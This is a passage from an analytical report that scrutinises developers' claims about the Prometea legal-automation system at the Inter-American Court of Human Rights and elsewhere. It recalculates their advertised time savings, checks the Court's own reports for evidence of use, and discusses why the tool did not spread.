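| Task | Without Prometea | With Prometea | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifying states that someone has requested an advisory opinion | 2 days | 2 minutes | 143,900% |
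| Searching the Court's judgments, then just over 300, for a topic | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 35,900% |
| Drafting resolutions on the legal aid fund for victims | 52 minutes | 4 minutes | 1,200% |

The first percentage is based on counting two days as 48 hours of work. With eight-hour days, it would be 47,900%. Based on the times, the second should be 17,900%, about half the stated figure, and the third is correct.

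IALAB later gave a fuller version on its website, which Saavedra and Upegui quote. It said the Court needed two to three full working days to send the notices to the representatives of 35 member states and associated organisations, while Prometea generated more than 100 notices in the Court's four official languages in under two minutes. Corvalán repeated most of this in 2020, but said a resolution took an hour or more to produce manually.

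IALAB was comparing the time to send notices with the time to generate them. Somebody still has to check and send the generated notices. At a minute per notice, checking 100 would take an hour and 40 minutes. That would still be a real saving over two days, but the two minutes don't include most of the remaining work. Word processors have long been able to merge a list of addresses into a standard letter. According to Macchiavelli Agrelo, Prometea also verified the addresses, which is harder, but she gives no error rate.

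The Court probably didn't need these notices very often. It issued 28 judgments and one advisory opinion in 2018, according to its annual report. Saving two days on each round of notices would help a small office, but the gain is minor compared with the problem in Bogotá, where thousands of new dockets arrived every day.

Macchiavelli Agrelo had better data for Buenos Aires. Her chart shows that Prometea detected a solution in 183 cases and was correct in 176 of them, which gives the 96% success rate that Corvalán reports. The chart doesn't show who judged the solutions correct. For the Inter-American Court, she gives only times, not the number of trials or mistakes.

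### Less risk than screening claims

Notices and searches are simpler and less risky tasks than the one Prometea attempted in Colombia. When a state or another body requests an advisory opinion, the Court knows whom it must notify and roughly what the letter should contain. A clerk can check each letter against a list, and the Court can resend any that go to the wrong ministry. The worst likely result is that a state learns of the request late and has less time to comment.

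A search tool has more influence, since a lawyer may overlook a precedent that it fails to return. But the lawyer reads the judgments it returns, colleagues may know the missing one, and a few hundred judgments are manageable. By contrast, a tutela that a program ranks too low may not be looked at again. Böhmer and colleagues cite a similar distinction from the Council of Europe, which considers document tools less risky because they work on texts without entering into the judge's reasoning.

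The legal aid resolutions are harder to classify. The fund helps victims who can't afford to litigate, so a resolution may decide whether someone receives money. IALAB said Prometea could "model" resolutions. This could mean that it filled in a template after staff had made the decision, which is clerical work, or that it proposed the decision, which is closer to what the predictive module did in Buenos Aires.

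Confidentiality could also have been a problem. Corvalán describes Prometea as software that runs, with its data, on a single server outside the organisation that uses it. This matters little for letters about a public request, but more for the finances of people suing a state, particularly since Argentina was one of the 20 states the Court could judge in 2018 and an Argentine prosecutor's office had helped build the software.

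### Corvalán at the Organization of American States

On 22 August 2018 Corvalán presented Prometea to the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States (OAS), where the member states' ambassadors meet. Argentina's mission had asked for a slot in February and again in July, according to documents that Saavedra and Upegui found.

In his summary of the presentation, Corvalán says public bodies shouldn't use technology to do the same things as before. He argues that many have only replaced paper bureaucracy with a digital one of clicks, open windows, and copying and pasting. He wants them to organize their data and then let AI do the repetitive work, and he writes that Prometea "transforms days into minutes or seconds".

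Corvalán also promises that automation will neither replace staff nor eliminate posts. Employees would move to more complex work that had been put off, and managers would support those who struggle with the change because of their age or lack of training. But employers would have to adopt this as policy, since the software doesn't guarantee it. Corvalán limits his optimism to the short and medium term.

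Finally, to limit the "dark side" of AI, he calls for algorithms that are transparent, traceable, as accessible as possible and free of discrimination, and for mandatory human supervision of both the process and the decisions. These principles are sound, and they would be easy to follow for notices, since a person could check every letter. The summary does not specify who would supervise at the Court, or whether outsiders could inspect the code.

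Corvalán writes that Prometea "was trained to be applied" at the Inter-American Court. This doesn't establish whether the Court used it daily, tried it once or never adopted it. It is also a weaker claim than the one in the slides from three months earlier, which described Prometea as already being applied.

In 2020 Corvalán again used the present tense, writing that Prometea "functions as a virtual assistant" at the Court. This is weaker evidence that the Court was using it then, because the same list also uses the present tense for the Colombian trial, which had already ended.

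### What the Court itself reported

Saavedra and Upegui searched the OAS server for confirmation that the Court had used Prometea and found only the August presentation. This is weak evidence that it hadn't, because the Court is an autonomous institution and publishes on its own website.

The Court's report for 2018 lists the agreements it signed that year: seven with national bodies, one with an association of public defenders and 13 with universities. None is with the Buenos Aires prosecutor's office or the University of Buenos Aires. The Court did record lesser contacts with the university, including a law congress that its president attended in October and an honorary doctorate for Judge Elizabeth Odio Benito in November.

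The chapter on publications and information covers the website, digital case files, the library and a digest of case law, but doesn't mention Prometea. The Court offered national bodies its own "advanced legal search engine" for human rights under its agreements with them. If staff could use that engine too, six hours seems long for a manual search, and Prometea's advantage may have been much smaller than the slides suggest.

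The Court could still have tried Prometea, perhaps in 2017 or without a formal agreement, and it may not have thought a tool for writing letters worth reporting. But regular use in three areas of its work would be a surprising omission from those chapters. The developers most likely prepared a version for the Court and demonstrated it, perhaps with some of the Court's documents. The claim that it went into service relies on the developers' own account.

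### Themis IA

The Court later adopted an AI tool for case law. On 1 July 2024, it announced Themis IA, a public website that collects what the Court has said about each article of the American Convention (Corte IDH, 2024). Users can search by article or legal concept. AI helps analyse, collect and organise the passages, using a human rights thesaurus to distinguish between different meanings of the same word.

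Themis IA has no documented link to Prometea, and the Court's release mentions neither Prometea nor IALAB. The Court presents Themis IA as an update of its digest, which covered four articles of the Convention in 2018. By the launch of Themis IA, users could consult 16. The Court's legal and information departments built the new version with a programme of GIZ, the German development agency, which had also worked on the digest.

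Themis IA overlaps with the search function that IALAB had advertised. If the Court had relied on Prometea for its searches, one might expect some trace of it in Themis IA, but the Court could have used Prometea internally and built Themis IA for the public. The release gives no accuracy figures for Themis IA either, so readers can't tell from it whether the Court ended up with a better tool.

### Other bodies

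In 2020 Corvalán wrote that Prometea had been "officially presented and has collaborated with" many organisations, but he did not distinguish talks from working systems. The organisations include the Inter-American Court, the Constitutional Court, the OAS, the United Nations, the universities of Oxford, Paris 1 and Milan, and the Administrative Court of Lombardy in Italy. Macchiavelli Agrelo's slides are on the website of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which suggests a presentation there. Corvalán does not describe any task that Prometea performed for the universities or the Italian court.

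That leaves few Latin American bodies, two of them in Argentina:

| Body | What is documented | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court of Colombia | A memorandum and a ten-week trial, followed by a different system | Agreement and pilot |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Developers' figures for three tasks | Announcement; use unconfirmed |
| OAS Permanent Council | The presentation of August 2018 | Demonstration |
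| Civil courts in one jurisdiction of Buenos Aires Province | A trial from August 2019, with results for 18 judgments | Pilot |
| Civil Registry of the city of Buenos Aires | Corvalán's statement that a year's 6,000 corrections take two months, down from eight | Use, according to the developer |

The Civil Registry is the most likely of these bodies to have used Prometea regularly, since correcting records is repetitive work and the registry is in Prometea's home city. For the bodies outside Argentina, there is no documented use of Prometea itself beyond a demonstration or a pilot.

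Chile has had its own court automation project, which *¿Puede una IA ser Su Señoría Ilustrísima?* (Gajardo González, Quimbayo Ocampo and Domínguez Huencho, 2025) discusses alongside Prometea as a separate example.

### Why it didn't spread further

Prometea needed retraining for each new kind of case, which made it hard to extend even within Argentina. Böhmer and colleagues, writing for the Argentine think tank CIPPEC, report that this raised doubts about whether the system could grow. They don't discuss foreign courts, but the problem should be worse abroad, where the laws, documents and legal vocabulary all differ.

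According to Corvalán, people who know an institution's documents have to work with the developers to refine the keywords Prometea uses to identify each type of file, and its predictions improve as the number of earlier cases grows. In Buenos Aires the developers had 2,400 judgments, mostly on recurring subjects. The Inter-American Court's entire case law was about an eighth that size and ranged from forced disappearances to political rights. There was therefore little data in San José for prediction, Prometea's best-known function, so it makes sense that the developers offered the Court help with letters, searches and forms.

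Those simpler functions were easier to transfer, but a court could also get them elsewhere, as the Inter-American Court did with its own search engine. Any institution that adopted Prometea would have needed people to maintain it. The Inter-American Court's 2018 staff list has three people in information technology for all its systems. Böhmer and colleagues found that Britain, Canada and Finland had specialised internal teams working continuously on their digital systems, so their projects did not depend entirely on outside suppliers.

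Wider adoption can require a common base across courts, as in Brazil. Its judiciary had more than fifty systems that didn't work together properly, and reduced them to 14 on a shared platform that the courts develop jointly. Brazilian courts must also register their AI tools and state each tool's purpose, risk level, data sources and audit results. Prometea had no such common base outside Buenos Aires, and its promoters had to start again with each institution.

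Funding may have mattered as much as the technology. A court without private donors like those in Colombia might have lost interest after a successful demonstration.

General-purpose AI has weakened the case for commissioning a system like Prometea, because a court can now try such a tool without first training one on its own cases for months. Since May 2024, the Buenos Aires prosecutor's office has used ChatGPT in some public employees' wage claims to analyse documents, suggest a classification and write a draft. Böhmer and colleagues report that drafting time fell from an hour to about ten minutes, but they count only 20 resolutions, so the evidence is slight.
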